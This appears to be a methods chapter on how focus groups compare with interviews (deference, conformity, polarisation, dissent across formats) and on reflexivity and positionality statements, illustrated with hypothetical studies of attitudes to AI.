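Focus group participants usually outnumber the moderator, so they can support each other in challenging a slanted question. If a moderator asks how schools should cope when AI replaces teachers, one teacher can reject the assumption that it will, and others can join in. The drinkers who disputed the cancer warnings similarly encouraged each other.

Someone is also more likely to object in a group simply because more people are present, as with the disclosures of mental illness in the Durham groups. A team could therefore hear objections in a larger share of groups than of interviews even if participants felt no freer to object in a group. The group would still have an advantage, because everyone present could discuss a single objection.

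A group also gives participants an audience, which can make criticism riskier. Two of the Danish participants were managers, and differences in rank can silence participants whom the moderator does not intimidate. Senior people may have similar reasons to prefer a private conversation. One managing partner told Empson that partners often can't be frank with each other, and that an interview was a chance to talk honestly to an outsider. In a focus group of executives from rival AI companies, the moderator might have little power, but the executives would still be careful about what they said.

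Earlier comparisons of focus groups and interviews can't establish how the moderator's authority affects answers, because they were not designed to vary it. In the Durham experiment, for example, the same woman led every session. Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning staff to an interview or a focus group, led by either the programme's trainer or an outsider.

| Share of staff who criticise the programme | Outsider leads | Trainer leads | Difference |
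|---|---|---|---|
| Individual interview | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Focus group | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

In this example, the trainer's presence suppresses much less criticism in the group than in an interview, so the group weakens her influence. If her presence made a difference of 30 points in both formats, the group would have offered no protection, however lively the discussion. Even when the group weakens her influence on what participants say, the trainer could still decide what their criticism meant when she coded the transcripts. Participants in the Danish study had no chance to correct her, because the researchers did not return the transcripts or ask them to check the findings.

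## How do rank and group pressure change what participants say?

The managers in the Danish focus groups may have silenced some staff, but participants also influence each other in ways that don't depend on rank. Different kinds of influence can look the same in a transcript. Suppose five engineers say that a new AI product is safe and a sixth says nothing. She may be deferring to her team leader, or reluctant to contradict five people whatever their rank. A talkative colleague may have used up the time. Or the discussion may have made her more confident in the product, because groups that lean one way often end up leaning further. Sending the team leader out of the room would help only if she was silent out of deference.

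### Deference to a senior colleague

In *The impact of status and social context on health service co-design*, Litchfield, Bentham and colleagues compared two focus groups about blood tests at general practices in the English West Midlands. Both included staff and patients and had the same moderator and topic guide. In the larger group, which had ten people, the most senior staff member, a practice manager, spoke 40% of the words, four times an equal share. A phlebotomist, who takes blood, said she would like patients to be tested on the same day so they needn't come back. The manager replied that the health service was "not a bottomless pit" and listed the nurses' other duties, and the phlebotomist agreed.

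The phlebotomist worked at a different practice, so the manager was not her boss. The researchers attribute the change to the manager's status, but the manager had also given a reason, which the phlebotomist may have found convincing. In the other group, staff and patients shared the conversation more evenly. That group had only five members, though, so its size could also explain the difference.

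How much people defer also depends on the topic. According to the review *Conflict in intensive care units*, 71% of trainee doctors were willing to raise a safety threat with a senior doctor, but only 20% would raise unprofessional behaviour. An engineer might likewise report a software fault in front of her manager but not mention that the manager had told her to skip a test.

A high-status person may influence what participants say even without speaking. In Beresford, Jones and colleagues' *Third-Party Effects in Stakeholder Interviews*, a scientist silently observed 12 of 24 individual interviews about water in Arizona. The researchers matched each observed interviewee with someone of the same sex and occupation who was interviewed without the scientist. They found no significant difference in how often people mentioned sensitive subjects, but this is weak evidence that the scientist had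 no effect, because each test compared only six word counts with six others. With the scientist present, interviewees stressed their own knowledge and voiced only complaints about the region's main water utility, whereas some of the others also praised it.

### Agreement with a majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant first heard several actors, posing as participants, give the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants repeated the mistake 36.8% of the time. A later meta-analysis by Bond and Smith found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports both figures, along with a replication with 202 students in Bern. The students went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer.

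Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, which have no correct answer. When the actors all said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of students agreed, compared with 29% when the actors all said no. Across the five questions, agreement differed by an average of 38 percentage points depending on the actors' answer.

This doesn't mean that the actors changed 38% of the answers. Suppose a share *c* of students copy the group, and a share *p* of the rest say yes because that is their own view. For the question about trade unions,

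*c* + (1 − *c*)*p* = 0.72 when the actors say yes, and

(1 − *c*)*p* = 0.29 when they say no.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *c* = 0.43, so *p* is about 0.51. If the students who copied the group held the same private views as the rest, about half of all students would have said yes on their own. The actors therefore moved the result by about 21 points in either direction. This is only an estimate, because no students answered the questions alone.

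The pressure could be weaker in focus groups than in these experiments, because participants can ask each other for reasons and seldom face five people who all give the same answer. But Franzen and Mader point out that their students may rarely have thought about the political questions. Many focus group participants have rarely thought about losing control of AI either, so they may be just as easy to sway. Similarity between participants could add to the pressure. Researchers usually put similar people together in a focus group, and *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian experiment in which people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

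Discussion can change the opinions people express. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) reports an experiment with 58 people, in which 38% changed their opinion on a local political issue after discussing it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Only 8% changed their opinion after reading information that contradicted their view. A discussion provides arguments as well as pressure, so some of the 38% may have changed their minds for good reasons, while others may have agreed aloud and kept their original opinion. Researchers can only tell the two groups apart by asking participants again in private.

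### One person does most of the talking

A talkative participant leaves the others less time to speak, even if nobody defers to that person. In a 90-minute group of eight, a moderator who speaks for a tenth of the time leaves the participants 81 minutes. If one participant speaks for 40% of that, the other seven have about seven minutes each instead of ten.

Group size may affect whether the person who talks most influences the others. In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) randomly assigned 150 students to groups of five or ten to discuss how a university should deal with plagiarism. Each student ranked 13 issues by importance before the discussion, then ranked them again afterwards according to what the group had said and agreed. In groups of ten, students' later rankings were closest to those of the person who had talked most.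 In groups of five, the person who talked most had no special influence, and students' later rankings were closest to those of the people they had talked with most.

The experiment did not test the group sizes in between, which are common for focus groups. It also measured what students thought the group had agreed, not what they believed themselves. So if a moderator ends a session by asking someone to sum up what "we" think, the answer may be the talker's opinion even if few people share it.

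Fay and colleagues then played the recordings to 100 other people, who agreed more about what had mattered in the large discussions than in the small ones. They favour the explanation that speakers in a large group address everyone, while speakers in a small group talk to one another and leave more unsaid. An analyst who wasn't in the room is in much the same position as these listeners, and may miss what two colleagues meant by a half-finished sentence even after rereading the transcript.

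### Moving further in the same direction

Suppose six people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, and their average is 7. If they conform to one another, their ratings will move closer to 7. If discussion raises the average to 8, the group has polarised, meaning it has moved further in the direction it already leaned. The textbook chapter *Working Groups* lists polarisation alongside groupthink. Psychologists noticed it in the early 1960s, when groups that discussed hypothetical dilemmas chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Later experiments found that initially cautious groups could become more cautious.

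One explanation for polarisation is that members of a worried group mostly hear reasons to worry, some of which are new to them. Another is that people like to seem at least as concerned as those around them, so they take a stronger position once they know where the others stand. Either process would make recruitment bias worse. In the earlier example of an invitation that attracted worried people, 56% of participants were very worried before anyone spoke, and polarisation could make the group more worried.

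Focus groups offer some evidence of this, although it is hard to interpret. Kitzinger cites a study by Geis and colleagues in which the partners of people with AIDS made more angry comments about doctors in groups than in interviews. The researchers suggested that participants reinforced each other's anger, but the groups may also have made it easier to express anger people already felt. To tell the difference, the researchers would have needed private ratings before and after the discussion. Many early polarisation experiments also required a joint decision, which a focus group does not.

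### Dissent in four formats

Namey, Guest and colleagues (2021), in *How does qualitative data collection modality affect disclosure of sensitive information*, tested whether people disagree more readily when they can't see each other. The participants were women who had recently been pregnant and hoped to be again, and they discussed medical risk in pregnancy, particularly from the Zika virus. One moderator led all 24 focus groups, six in each format, using the same guide. One question asked how Zika affected the women's views on abortion. The researchers counted a group as containing dissent if anyone contradicted an opinion another member had already given.

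| Format | Participants | Groups with dissent | Gave no opinion | Said the format made them more willing to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 27 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 54% |
| Video | 33 | 3 of 6 | 6 | 35% |
| Text chat | 33 | 5 of 6 | 4 | 84% |
| Message board | 38 | 5 of 6 | 8 | 76% |

Dissent came up in ten of the 12 text groups and four of the 12 groups whose members could see each other, so it was 2.5 times as common in text. The article reports 2.8 times, with a p-value of 0.01, but an exact test on the published counts gives a p-value of 0.036. A counting or printing error may explain the mismatch, because the article's figures would roughly fit 11 text groups with dissent. The difference is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the evidence is weaker than the article suggests.

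The text groups were also bigger, with an average of 5.9 members compared with 5.0, which gave them more potential dissenters. This explains little of the gap. Eight of the 12 in-person and video groups had no dissent. If people in text groups were no more likely to dissent, the chance of a text group having none would be

(8/12)^(5.9/5.0) ≈ 0.62.

About 38% of text groups would then contain dissent, far fewer than the 83% that did.

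Two other explanations are harder to rule out. First, the women in each format may have differed, because the researchers randomly assigned women to a group or an interview but filled the formats in order of enrolment. They repeated the cycle six times, which makes a large difference less likely. Second, several people can type at once in a text chat, so a woman might contradict an answer she hadn't yet read, which takes less courage than disagreeing with someone across a table.

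The in-person groups seemed to go well by the usual standards. Everyone answered the question, and 85% of the women said they had felt very comfortable. Yet these groups produced the least dissent, with only one of the six voicing a disagreement, so comfort doesn't prove that participants spoke frankly. If five in six groups in every format contained a disagreement, as the text groups suggest, then four of the five in-person groups without dissent would have had a disagreement and not voiced it. The researchers could have checked this, because each woman had stated her position on abortion in a written survey beforehand, but the article doesn't compare those answers with what the women said in their groups.

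The experiment gives AI risk researchers a reason not to assume that a face-to-face group agrees when nobody dissents, but it can't show how much disagreement a group discussing AI risk would hide. Most adults have a view on abortion and know that others may condemn them for it. Few people expect to lose friends over whether AI could escape human control, so participants may find it easier to disagree about it. But they may also be less sure of their opinions and quicker to drop them. The subject could matter more to employees of an AI company, who might miss a promotion for doubting a product.

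### What water officials wrote and what they said

*Comparing focus group and individual responses on sensitive topics* (2010) compared what 55 people involved in water policy in Phoenix, Arizona, said in groups with what they wrote in private. White, Wutich and colleagues (2010), in *Credibility, salience, and legitimacy of boundary objects*, describe what seem to be the same sessions but report 62 participants. Policymakers, data analysts and consultants watched a computer model of the region's future water supply, then typed their opinions of it before discussing it with people who did similar work. An outside facilitator led the sessions, which made it easier to criticise the model.

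The written answers and the discussions were similar on moderately sensitive subjects, but on very sensitive ones participants sometimes held back in the group and sometimes said more. *Focusing on Higher Quality Focus Groups* (2008), a conference poster by Gartin, Wutich and colleagues, gives early figures for three of these subjects as average percentages of statements.

| Subject | Private answers | Group discussion |
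|---|---|---|
| Whether the model was scientifically sound | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Phoenix's vulnerability to a breakdown in its water supply | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Political obstacles to decisions about water | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The researchers argue that participants avoided subjects that could embarrass them without any benefit. Someone who questions a model in front of colleagues may reveal that they have misunderstood it. Talking about political obstacles was also risky, because it could involve inside information, but participants could learn something useful from each other.

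This explanation is plausible, although the researchers inferred people's motives from the results. The order of the tasks could explain some of the differences, because everyone wrote first and may not have bothered to repeat a criticism of the model that they had just typed. That would not explain why political obstacles came up more in the discussion, but one colleague's story about a blocked policy could easily have reminded others of their own.

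Officials who regulate AI could face the same choice. One might write in a private questionnaire that she can't tell whether a company's safety tests are any good, then spend the group discussion talking about which minister is delaying the rules. A researcher who read only the transcript would conclude that politics was the main problem, but the questionnaires alone might not mention the minister.

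### Silence and interruption as evidence

Kitzinger (1994), in *The methodology of focus groups*, stresses the importance of interaction, and people often work out what they think by talking to others. For example, patients who blame themselves for not understanding a doctor may discover that everyone in the group was confused, and start to discuss whether a leaflet would help, which may not have occurred to any of them before. Describing these effects as distortions assumes that each person already has a private opinion which the group hides or changes, and that is not always true.

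Pressure to keep quiet can be informative too. In one of Kitzinger's groups, held in a residential home for old people, some residents interrupted those who criticised the staff, crying "you can't complain". The interruptions made it harder to find out what was wrong with the care, but they also showed that some residents feared punishment by the staff, which a satisfaction questionnaire might have missed. *Discomfort, discord and discontinuity as data* (2000), which draws on three health projects, similarly advises researchers to study how participants handle opinions that are hard to express.

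An analyst can use a participant's silence as evidence only if something in the transcript helps explain it, such as an interruption or a sudden change of subject. Otherwise, the participant may just have been bored. Comments also need careful interpretation. Hollander (2004) warns in *The Social Contexts of Focus Groups* that status and relationships lead participants to shape what they say strategically as well as to withhold information.

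### Two groups of engineers

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that manages customers' databases. A researcher randomly divides 12 engineers into two groups of six and asks each group about the risks. Their manager joins one group and opens by saying the team is comfortable with the release. Two engineers say they agree, and a third says the agent passed its tests. A fourth starts to say "apart from the backups", but the manager says this is already on the list, and nobody mentions backups again.

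In the group without the manager, an engineer says that the agent deleted a backup during testing. A colleague says she saw the same thing happen on another project, and a third participant explains that the permission check doesn't cover backups. A fourth says "totally". By the end, someone has called the release reckless, and nobody objects.

An analyst who codes both transcripts for agreement would find that one group considers the product safe and the other dangerous. But the engineer who mentioned the tests didn't say they were good enough. The remark about backups is the only sign of doubt in that session, and the manager cut it short. She may have been hiding a problem, or she may really have scheduled a repair.

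The other group's agreement is stronger evidence where people added details of their own. Someone can check the company's logs for the second deleted backup and the gap in the permission check, while "totally" adds almost nothing. There is more reason to be cautious about the word "reckless", because the group may have polarised and the one person who knew about a repair was not there to mention it. With only one group of each kind, the difference could also come from which engineers happened to be in which group.

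The analyst could report that three engineers described a fault when the manager was absent, and that nobody pursued it when she was there. Even if the logs confirm the fault, the session with the manager is still worth analysing, because it probably resembles the meeting where the company will decide on the release. Engineers who drop the subject of backups in a focus group may also drop it in that meeting.

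## What is reflexivity, and does it improve the findings?

Reflexivity requires researchers to examine their own influence while a study is under way, so that they can act on what they find. Suppose two researchers at a charity that campaigns for stricter AI laws hold six focus groups with call-centre workers. After the second group, they count the moderator's follow-up questions in the transcripts. She asked for more detail after 18 of 24 worried remarks about AI, but only 6 of 20 hopeful ones. From the third group on, she tries to ask for an example whenever someone describes an effect of AI, good or bad.

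If the researchers had noticed the pattern a year later, it would have been too late to correct it. Lumsden, in *Reflexivity*, traces the word "reflexive" to a root meaning to bend back upon oneself, and contrasts it with reflection, which is thinking about something after the event. Markham, in *Reflexivity*, compares reflection to looking in a mirror, and reflexivity to trying to watch yourself looking in it. A moderator reflects when she admits that she worries about AI, and is reflexive when she counts her follow-up questions to see how the worry affects her behaviour.

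Reflexivity also differs from disclosure of interests, which tells readers who paid for a study or employs its authors. The two researchers could have named the charity in their article without opening the transcripts. Reflexivity differs from bias control too, which covers measures that work whether or not researchers understand their own leanings, such as hiring a moderator who has no stake in AI laws. Reflexivity and bias control can overlap, as with the new rule about follow-up questions, which controls a bias that the researchers found by being reflexive.

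### Four kinds of question

A typology that Walsh published in 2003 divides reflexivity into four overlapping kinds: personal, interpersonal, methodological and contextual.

Personal reflexivity deals with the researchers' own expectations, experiences and motives. Someone who studies AI risk would have to ask which result would disappoint them. The charity's researchers might be disappointed to find that workers like the new software, because the next campaign depends on workers being afraid of it.

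Interpersonal reflexivity means examining how relationships affect the research. The moderator considers what participants think she wants to hear, and what could happen to them if they say something else. Relationships within the team matter too. If the charity's director leads the analysis, a junior analyst who finds a hopeful theme may decide not to mention it.

Methodological reflexivity means asking which answers the chosen method made hard to give. The topic guide for the British defence groups, for example, did not cover human extinction.

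Contextual reflexivity means considering what was happening around the session and how the study might affect participants. If they work in a call centre, for example, their employer may have announced a chatbot the week before. The published report may also give managers a list of the workers' objections to prepare for, which the workers did not intend when they agreed to take part.

A team can answer one of these questions at length and neglect the others. For example, researchers might write three paragraphs about their upbringing without addressing whether the news story they showed participants was a demand cue.

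### Diaries, notes and debriefings

Researchers can start a reflexive diary before the first session. For example, a moderator might write in March that she expects workers to fear for their jobs, then compare this with the themes she identifies in June. If they match closely, she may have known the workers well or found what she was looking for, so the matching themes are worth checking again. She can also answer the questions in her own topic guide, either alone or with a colleague interviewing her. If she struggles to give a hopeful answer to a question, its wording may be steering participants towards a worried one.

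Notes written straight after a session record what the transcript won't show, such as the moderator's irritation with a participant or her relief when someone finally mentioned redundancies. During analysis, some researchers separately label their own reactions to each passage. If the passages that annoyed the analyst are also the ones she left out of every theme, she has a reason to go back to them.

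In a debriefing, colleagues may notice what the moderator cannot. *Researcher–researched relationship in qualitative research* (Råheim, Magnussen and colleagues, 2016) describes an unusually thorough version, in which six health researchers met six times over two years. Each chose one of her earlier projects and made drawings of her experience as a researcher in it. They then discussed the drawings in pairs and as a group.

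The discussions suggested that researchers do not fully control their studies. Women with chronic pain or a history of cancer had used their interviews to tell the full story of their illness, and the interviewers found it hard to interrupt, though they wanted to know about the women's current lives. Participants in one study knew that the interviewer was a nurse, while those in the other did not know that theirs was a physiotherapist. Råheim and colleagues suggest that how participants perceive the interviewer's professional role can influence what they reveal.

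These conversations took place after the studies, so by Lumsden's definition they were closer to reflection than to reflexivity. They could improve the researchers' next projects but not interviews they had already done. All six women were also colleagues in health science. If everyone at a debriefing in an AI safety organisation expects a catastrophe, nobody may notice that the topic guide assumes one. The meeting would be less comfortable, but probably more useful, if it included a colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

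Readers see little of this work unless the team publishes it, usually in a positionality statement. These statements are rare in some fields. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024) found only four articles that discussed their authors' positions even indirectly. In one, a team of Black men and women who studied Black women in computing wrote that they had included all the variation in the interviews and had not rejected experiences that differed from their own. This is more informative than a list of identities because it describes a decision, although readers cannot check it without the transcripts.

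### An error to reduce or a resource to use

Researchers who practise reflexivity disagree about its purpose. Some treat subjectivity as a consistent error that they can correct for once they know its direction. A common technique is bracketing, in which researchers try to set aside their beliefs while they collect and analyse the data.

Others treat subjectivity as a resource for interpretation. Field and Derksen (2020) call it one of qualitative methodology's "best assets" and worry that the push for mechanical objectivity in quantitative research will lead people to associate subjectivity with poor quality. For example, a call-centre worker might say that the new AI system is "good for my handling time". An analyst who has never worked in a call centre might take this as praise. A former call-centre worker would know that managers rank staff by how quickly they finish each call, and might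 suspect that the speaker is afraid of missing a target.

Karhulahti (2024) points out in *Positionality statements in science* that outsiders have advantages too. A researcher who isn't Korean may miss signals in South Korean medical interviews that Korean colleagues find obvious, but may see other meanings more clearly.

The two rationales lead to different practice when analysts disagree. Suppose the outsider labels the remark about handling time "benefit of AI" and the former call-centre worker labels it "pressure from targets". If subjectivity is an error, the disagreement means the codes are unreliable, so the analysts would tighten the definitions, code the passages again and report how often they agree. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, reject agreement as a measure of quality for that kind of work. Two analysts may agree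 only because they have learned to apply the same rule. Braun and Clarke would use a second analyst to enrich the interpretation, so the two might discuss what each had noticed and end up with a theme about AI helping people to cope with their targets.

| Decision | Subjectivity as an error | Subjectivity as a resource |
|---|---|---|
| Who should analyse the transcripts | Someone without a stake in the result | Someone whose experience helps them understand the participants |
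| What to do with a strong reaction to a remark | Set it aside | Ask what prompted it |
| What to do when analysts disagree | Clarify the codes until they agree | Explore what each of them saw |
| What a positionality statement is for | Warning readers about a possible distortion | Explaining how the authors reached their interpretation |

Each approach can lead analysts to misread the remark about handling time. If the codebook defines any positive comment as a benefit, the analysts will agree perfectly and miss the participant's meaning. But the former call-centre worker may be reading her own old job into the remark, and a reader who is told only that her experience was a resource can't tell whether she is. The rest of the transcript might help. If the participant complained about targets ten minutes earlier, that supports the interpretation regardless of who is reading.

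The better rationale therefore depends on the claim. If a team reports that 20 of 40 participants mentioned losing their jobs, another analyst should get about the same number. Explaining what those participants feared about losing their jobs requires interpretation, and a second reading may improve that interpretation even if the analysts never fully agree.

Psychedelic research shows how researchers' personal experience can both help their work and bias it. *Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* (Jylkkä and Mustamo, 2025) surveyed 111 academics in the field, 85% of whom had taken classic psychedelics such as LSD. Two-thirds said their own experiences had helped their research, and 82% saw a substantial risk that such experiences bias researchers' results. Those who had used psychedelics more also tended to have higher hopes for what the drugs could do for individuals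 and society. This doesn't show that the drugs changed their opinions, because enthusiasts may be more likely to take them.

Many people work on AI risk because they fear a catastrophe, which raises a similar problem. Their technical knowledge may help them understand an engineer's half-finished remark about a model that hides its abilities, but their hope that the public will share their fear isn't knowledge. Calling subjectivity a resource justifies using what a researcher knows about the participants' world, but not a preference for one result.

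### Three objections to positionality statements

Sociologist Jukka Savolainen and colleagues argue in *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023) that scholars should avoid positionality statements altogether. They accept that the statements respond to genuine concerns about the limits of knowledge, but give three reasons why the statements are the wrong response.

*Authors cannot credibly describe their own bias.* Supporters of the statements accept that a researcher's position limits what the researcher can see. The argument is that the researcher writes the statement from that same position, so the same limits apply to it and readers have no reason to trust it. Savolainen made this point in UnHerd (2023), writing that we can try to be open about our blind spots but by definition can never see them.

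The feminist geographer Rose (1997) had raised a similar difficulty a quarter of a century earlier in *Situating knowledges*. She recalls interviewing a working-class Scottish man in an arts centre café. When a friend of his walked past, he joked that he was being interviewed for Radio 4, a national BBC station. He may have been referring to the tape recorder or to Rose's middle-class English accent. She wasn't even sure whether he had said "Radio 4" or "Radio Forth", a local commercial station. She could not work out what the joke indicated about their positions, let alone how to write it into the research. She concluded that researchers should stop assuming they can know themselves and their setting completely, not that they should stop examining their positions.

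This is also the weak point in the argument by Savolainen and colleagues. It shows that a reflexivity statement will be incomplete, but an incomplete statement can still contain something true and useful. The charity's researchers may not know all their motives, but they know who pays them, and anyone can check this. Karhulahti compares reflections written before a study to auxiliary hypotheses, which here are explicit assumptions about how the researcher might affect the findings. Some will be wrong, and others will miss an influence that mattered. It is still reasonable to ask for them, just as it is reasonable to ask scientists to report every excluded data point even though readers can't be certain that they have.

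Savolainen and colleagues argue that the bias that matters is in the literature as a whole, and that open competition between ideas, tested against evidence, reduces it regardless of who proposed each idea. They conclude that readers don't need authors' biographies. Writing in UnHerd, Savolainen says biased researchers are not a problem as long as they follow the rules of science.

This works well when others can repeat the test. If a chemist who dislikes a theory reports a result against it, a rival can run the reaction again. But nobody can hold the charity's second focus group again and ask the hopeful workers for examples. Another team could hold new groups, but with different people at a later time, and it would help that team to know what to do differently. The correction also depends on having rivals. If nearly everyone who studies public fears about AI hopes to find them, there may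 be no rival who would look for the opposite.

Savolainen concedes part of this. He told the psychiatrist Sally Satel, in an interview quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Problematic positionality statements* (2023), that it makes sense to be concerned about fieldworkers' characteristics when they alone collect and interpret the data. This is the case in many focus group studies, including the Danish study of self-harm, in which the trainer led every discussion and coded the transcripts. Karhulahti similarly considers positionality statements most useful where a study depends heavily on one person's judgement.

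*The statements harm scientific norms.* The claim is that positionality statements "undermine the very norms and practices that safeguard the impartiality of research" by asking scholars to disclose information about themselves. One such norm is universalism, the principle that a claim should face the same tests whoever makes it. Blind peer review protects this norm by hiding the author's identity from reviewers. A positionality statement reveals part of that identity, so reviewers may judge the person instead of the work.

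As a student in Helsinki, Savolainen had an essay published because the editor confused him with an established writer of the same name. About ten years later, while still a graduate student, he criticised a Harvard professor in a top journal, and he credits blind review for the chance. Satel imagines a case where disclosure distorts the review. If a researcher says in a paper on rape trauma that she has been raped, a reviewer might soften or leave out fair criticism for fear of hurting her.

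Aidnography's *Bad-faith academic publishing* (2023), a hostile response to the article, shows how easily a dispute can turn to the people involved. It notes that the lead author had written for UnHerd, that another author worked at a Catholic college, and that three of the four could be "read as white men", and it warns readers against debating the article on its merits. The blogger did not need a positionality statement to find any of this. Leaving statements out can protect authors during blind review, but it does little once their names are on the article.

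Some people who share none of Savolainen's politics also see harm in requiring disclosure. *Thinking through the micro-politics of disclosure/exposure while researching race and gender* reports, from its authors' experience, that journals and reviewers ask women, particularly Black and Indigenous women, for more detailed statements. These women have to explain how they avoided bias when they study their own communities, and may feel they must justify the work with a personal story.

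A journal could avoid much of the harm by keeping the statement from reviewers until they have judged the methods, as it can with a funding declaration. It could also ask only for relevant details. Karhulahti rejects the "shopping list" of group identities, because a researcher's gender may matter in a study of how men and women interact, but a clinical background would matter more in a study of psychiatric patients. He also thinks journals should not make statements compulsory.

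Pownall and Cordoba are more enthusiastic about positionality statements. Writing for the higher education site Wonkhe, they argue that statements are relevant to all research, including statistical work, because people with particular commitments choose the questions, samples and categories. They say statements also help researchers consider whose perspectives they leave out and what harm their work might do. But they admit that many are tokenistic lists that don't explain how the researchers' positions influenced the study. The argument has continued in psychology, where *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026) criticises the assumptions behind the practice.

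The replies adequately defend some statements, but not the kind that Savolainen and colleagues most often have in mind. UnHerd quotes one from the *American Sociological Review* in which the authors say that they are white and middle to upper-middle class, that one is a mother and the other isn't, and that they are committed to anti-racist and feminist principles. Readers could make opposite guesses about how these facts affected a study of poor Black mothers. The statement would be more useful if the authors had said which question they changed as a result.

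### Confession is not a cure

Reflexivity also has critics who value qualitative research. Pillow's *Confession, catharsis, or cure?* (2003) examines how researchers use reflexivity to legitimise and validate their work. A researcher may confess to a bias, feel better, and expect readers to treat the bias as corrected. The Danish team honestly disclosed that its trainer had a double role, but this did not change who had led the discussions. Pillow prefers a reflexivity that leaves researchers uncomfortable with what they claim to know.

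The sociologist Michael Lynch argued in 2000 against treating reflexivity as an academic virtue or a source of privileged knowledge. He counted more than twenty kinds of reflexivity, so praising a study as "reflexive" means little unless the writer explains which kind. Self-examination is not unique to qualitative work either. *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (2024) quotes Lynch's remark that "standard conceptions of science emphasize systematic self-criticism". A physicist who checks whether a passing lorry shook the equipment is doing something similar to a moderator who checks whether her nodding encouraged an answer.

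Andy Crabtree, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, wrote that article after a leading journal rejected *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, a study by Crabtree and colleagues. The reviewers thought that the small set of interviews compromised its findings. Crabtree objected to judging qualitative work by the number of interviews, and the article drew seven published commentaries. Crabtree replied in *Author's response to commentaries on H is for Human* (2026) and was just as critical of positionality statements, because accounts of the researcher's self can get in the way of understanding the people in the study. Readers need to know how the researchers dealt with participants and came to understand them.

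Crabtree also asks reviewers to check that a study's findings are plain to see in the material it presents. This check would catch an author who claims that workers are terrified but quotes only mild complaints, but it would miss the bias of the charity's moderator, whose first two transcripts contain many detailed fears and few detailed hopes because she asked more follow-up questions about the fears. The practical account of the research that Crabtree requests could expose the problem, but only if it is detailed enough to include who got a follow-up question.

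### Do statements change what readers believe?

A positionality statement is supposed to help readers judge a study. *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021) found that readers' own attitudes influenced how they used such information. Its two experiments included 621 people, most of them women and most with some university education. Each participant read a research proposal by a fictional Dr Lohr. In the first experiment, Dr Lohr planned to study how people react to queer colleagues and identified as either homosexual or not homosexual. In the second, Dr Lohr planned to study how people see vegans and either was or wasn't vegan.

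Participants then rated how credible they expected the findings to be, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows how many points this rating changed when Dr Lohr belonged to the group being studied, for participants whose attitude towards the topic was one standard deviation above or below the average. The figures are converted from the published regression results.

| Topic | Readers with more favourable attitudes | Readers with less favourable attitudes |
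|---|---|---|
| Queer employees | +0.46 | −0.33 |
| Vegans | +0.35 | −0.61 |

The same disclosure made the research more credible to some readers and less credible to others, before they had seen any results. In the second experiment, less favourable readers also became more critical of veganism research as a whole. By analogy, a researcher who discloses a job at an AI safety organisation might gain the trust of readers who already fear AI and lose the trust of those who don't. The disclosure would then be a poor guide to how much weight to give the findings, although readers may react differently to an employer than to an identity.

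The experiments can't show whether a statement is better than none, because Dr Lohr disclosed something in every version. They also measured reactions to a plan, and readers who can inspect a finished study's transcripts and methods may pay less attention to the author's identity.

Average effects can hide this division. Neither experiment found a significant difference in credibility across all readers. *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* reports three preregistered studies, conducted in German, in which readers responded to an author's academic expertise but not to personal expertise. This could mean personal connections don't matter to readers, or that favourable and unfavourable reactions cancelled out.

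Researchers who would have to make the disclosures are also divided. In the psychedelics survey, 43% agreed that disclosing personal use makes a researcher's work more credible and 32% disagreed. About half thought researchers should be open about it, but 41% felt able to discuss their own experience, or lack of it, in public. A requirement to disclose illegal drug use would be harder for some authors to meet than for others, just as a requirement to disclose fears about AI might be easier to meet at a safety charity than at an AI company.

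None of this shows whether reflexivity improves the findings, because trust in a study is different from its quality. Improvement is most likely in cases like the follow-up questions in the call-centre study. The researchers found a specific imbalance and changed the moderator's behaviour, so hopeful workers in the later groups could give details they would otherwise have kept to themselves. A diary that changes no decision is unlikely to improve the findings in this way.

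An experiment could at least test how reflexivity affects the analysis. Forty teams would receive the same recordings of focus groups on AI, half made up of people who fear an AI catastrophe and half of people who don't. The organisers would randomly assign half of each kind of team to keep diaries and hold debriefings. Suppose that without these practices, the fearful teams code 60% of ambiguous remarks as fear of AI and the others code 30%. If the gap is 10 points instead of 30 among the teams with diaries and debriefings, reflexivity has made the results depend less on who did the analysis.

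Someone who regards subjectivity as a resource might not want the gap to shrink, since the two kinds of team may have noticed different things. That person could instead ask the original participants which interpretations best captured what they meant, without revealing which teams had kept diaries. Reflexivity might pass only one of these tests.

### Rewriting a statement

The charity's researchers might first write a positionality statement like this:

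> Both authors are white women with university degrees who live in a large city. One is a parent. We recognise that our backgrounds influence how we see technology.

It may all be true, but it doesn't tell readers whether the authors are likely to overstate or understate workers' fears. It also leaves out the employer. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) recommends that authors consider how their discipline, experiences and goals might affect their work, and says that they need not disclose demographic or other sensitive details. Following this advice, the researchers could write:

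> We work for a charity that campaigns for stricter AI laws, which would benefit from evidence that workers fear AI. Before the study, we expected most participants to fear for their jobs. In the first two groups, the moderator asked for more detail after 18 of 24 worried remarks but only 6 of 20 hopeful ones. From the third group on, she tried to ask for an example after every remark about an effect of AI. She asked for one after 41 of 54 worried remarks and 36 of 48 hopeful ones. We report the first two groups separately. The archive holds both versions of the topic guide, the dated diary entry with our predictions, and all six anonymised transcripts.

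The statement now makes clear the authors' stake and the direction in which it might have biased the findings. It also identifies the decision that stake could have affected, which was whom to ask for more detail. The moderator followed up 75% of worried remarks and 30% of hopeful ones before the change, and about 75% of both afterwards. The statement no longer mentions the authors' race and parenthood because, as far as the authors know, nothing in this study depended on them. They might belong in a study of how parents talk about chatbots and children.

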